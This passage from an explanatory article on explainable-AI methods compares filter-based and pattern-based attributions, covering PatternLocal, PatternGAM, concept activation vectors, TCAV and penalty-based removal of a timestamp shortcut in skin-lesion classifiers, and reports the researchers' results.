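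However, the cut-off helps PatternLocal in the comparison by distance. A gradient map reduced to its highest scores may consist of a few pixels on a single lesion. Since every scan has three to five lesions, most of that score would have to be moved to the others, which adds to the distance even if every pixel was correctly placed. Without a cut-off, integrated gradients reaches a distance of 0.101, so PatternLocal's 0.102 is no better. By share of the score on lesions, PatternLocal is behind all the gradient-based methods in the table, although their results varied widely from scan to scan.

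The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a test on EEG recordings of people imagining movements. The explanations were physiologically plausible, but nobody knows exactly which channels should get credit in real recordings.

PatternLocal needs representative training data near each input, which is a problem where data are scarce or private. The data must also be aligned, so that the same position represents roughly the same thing in every example. Medical scans taken from a standard angle meet this condition, but holiday photographs generally don't, and VGG-16's training images are more like the photographs.

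### Models that add up curves

A generalised additive model computes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with a separate curve for each feature. These curves can mislead in the same way as weights, although many researchers call such models interpretable because a user can look at the curves. Suppose x₁ = y + d² and x₂ = d, with d again unrelated to y. The model x₁ − x₂² recovers y exactly, and its curve for x₂ is a downward parabola. A user could conclude that extreme values of x₂ go with a low y, although x₂ is unrelated to y.

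*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the pattern to this case with PatternGAM. Like the linear pattern, PatternGAM works back from the model's output to each feature separately, but it also handles non-linear features. In the example, the output equals y, which is unrelated to x₂ in any form, so x₂ should get no credit. PatternGAM is not a substitute for PatternLocal, because a model that adds up one curve per feature can't solve the three-feature problem, which depends on a product of two signals.

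Haufe and colleagues state that both methods have the statistical association property "under well-defined conditions". For PatternLocal, the association would have to be local, because in the three-feature example the method credits x₁ and x₂, though each is independent of the class over the whole dataset. Among cases with t near −1, however, a higher x₁ makes the negative class more likely.

### Concepts as directions inside a network

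The distinction between filter and pattern also matters for a network's internal representations. A concept activation vector is a direction in one layer's activations that stands for something a person can name, such as a striped texture or a sticking plaster on skin. To find it, researchers usually collect images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. These weights are a filter, so they also reflect any distractors the classifier had to cancel.

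Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replaced the weights with a pattern:

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

where a is the vector of activations and t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest. For a label with only these two values, h is half the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Nobody has to train a classifier or choose its settings.

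Unlike PatternLocal, this regression uses the label. The classifier is only a tool the researcher added, and its output is of no interest in itself. The network under study supplies the activations.

Different uses of concept vectors call for different directions. The filter is better for detecting whether an image contains the concept, as it was for the designer of a brain–computer interface. To add or remove the concept, the vector should point in the direction activations move when the concept is present. Suppose two activations behave like the inputs in the 2017 toy case, with the concept as the signal. The filter (1, −1) detects the concept correctly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations to insert the concept would also lower the second activation, which the real concept never does.

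### Testing whether a network uses a concept

TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept by multiplying the concept vector by the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. It then reports the share of the concept's images for which the product is positive. Pahde and colleagues take a share near 0.5 to mean that the concept has little influence.

Suppose the gradient is (1, −1) and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1). Adding the concept raises the output through the first activation and lowers it equally through the second, so the correct sensitivity is zero. If there is strong noise along the first activation, a classifier trained to detect the concept learns to ignore that activation, and its weights are close to (0, 1). Their dot product with the gradient is then about −1, so the concept seems to count against the class. Strong noise along the second activation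 instead gives weights near (1, 0) and a dot product of about +1. Using the pattern, (1, 1), in place of the weights gives 0 in both cases.

The gradient in this calculation is a filter, as it should be. The pattern gives the change in activations that comes with the concept, and the gradient gives the output's response to that change.

Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV on computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the beak or the wings. All other parts varied at random, so the networks had to use the defining part, and the TCAV share should have been far from 0.5. Using patterns put the share as far from 0.5 as possible for both VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while using classifier weights left it closer to 0.5. In one case, noise in the weights made wings appear to lower VGG-16's score for a class that the wings defined. For ResNet-18, every version reached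 the maximum distance from 0.5.

The researchers also compared the vectors with the true direction of concepts they had inserted themselves, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They could measure this direction by running the same photograph through the network with and without the timestamp. Patterns were closer to it in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, while the classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The closer match is almost guaranteed if the concept is unrelated to everything else in the images, because the pattern is the difference between the two groups' average activations, which then estimates the change in activations that the concept causes.

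### Removing a shortcut

A more demanding test is whether the vectors help to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on the skin photographs after stamping 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures, which encouraged the networks to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then continued the training with an additional penalty,

(∇f · h)²

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the activations. The penalty teaches the network not to respond along the concept direction h, so an inaccurate h makes it unlearn the wrong thing.

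For VGG-16, the share of LRP's relevance that fell on the timestamp was 0.62 before the correction, 0.54 after correction with the best of four kinds of classifier weights, and 0.26 after correction with the pattern. For real sticking plasters, the share fell from 0.51 to 0.43 with the best classifier weights and to 0.31 with the pattern.

On ResNet-18, LRP's share fell only from 0.30 to 0.28 with the pattern. Yet accuracy on test images that all carried a timestamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier weights. The network had evidently become much less dependent on the timestamp, but the attribution maps barely showed this. The correction also reduced accuracy on photographs without timestamps from 0.84 to 0.76.

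The pattern did not always give the best correction. In another experiment, the researchers brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one age group. On brightened test images, ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 0.67 when corrected with the pattern and 0.74 when corrected with the best classifier weights. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the brightness.

A small example shows why that would matter. Suppose one activation is 1 when a timestamp is present and another is 1 when the lesion is a melanoma, and both are otherwise 0. If 80 per cent of the stamped images and 20 per cent of the others show melanomas, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0.6). Correcting a network with this direction would also remove some of the information it uses to detect melanoma. A classifier trained to detect the timestamp would find (1, 0),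 the correct direction. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.
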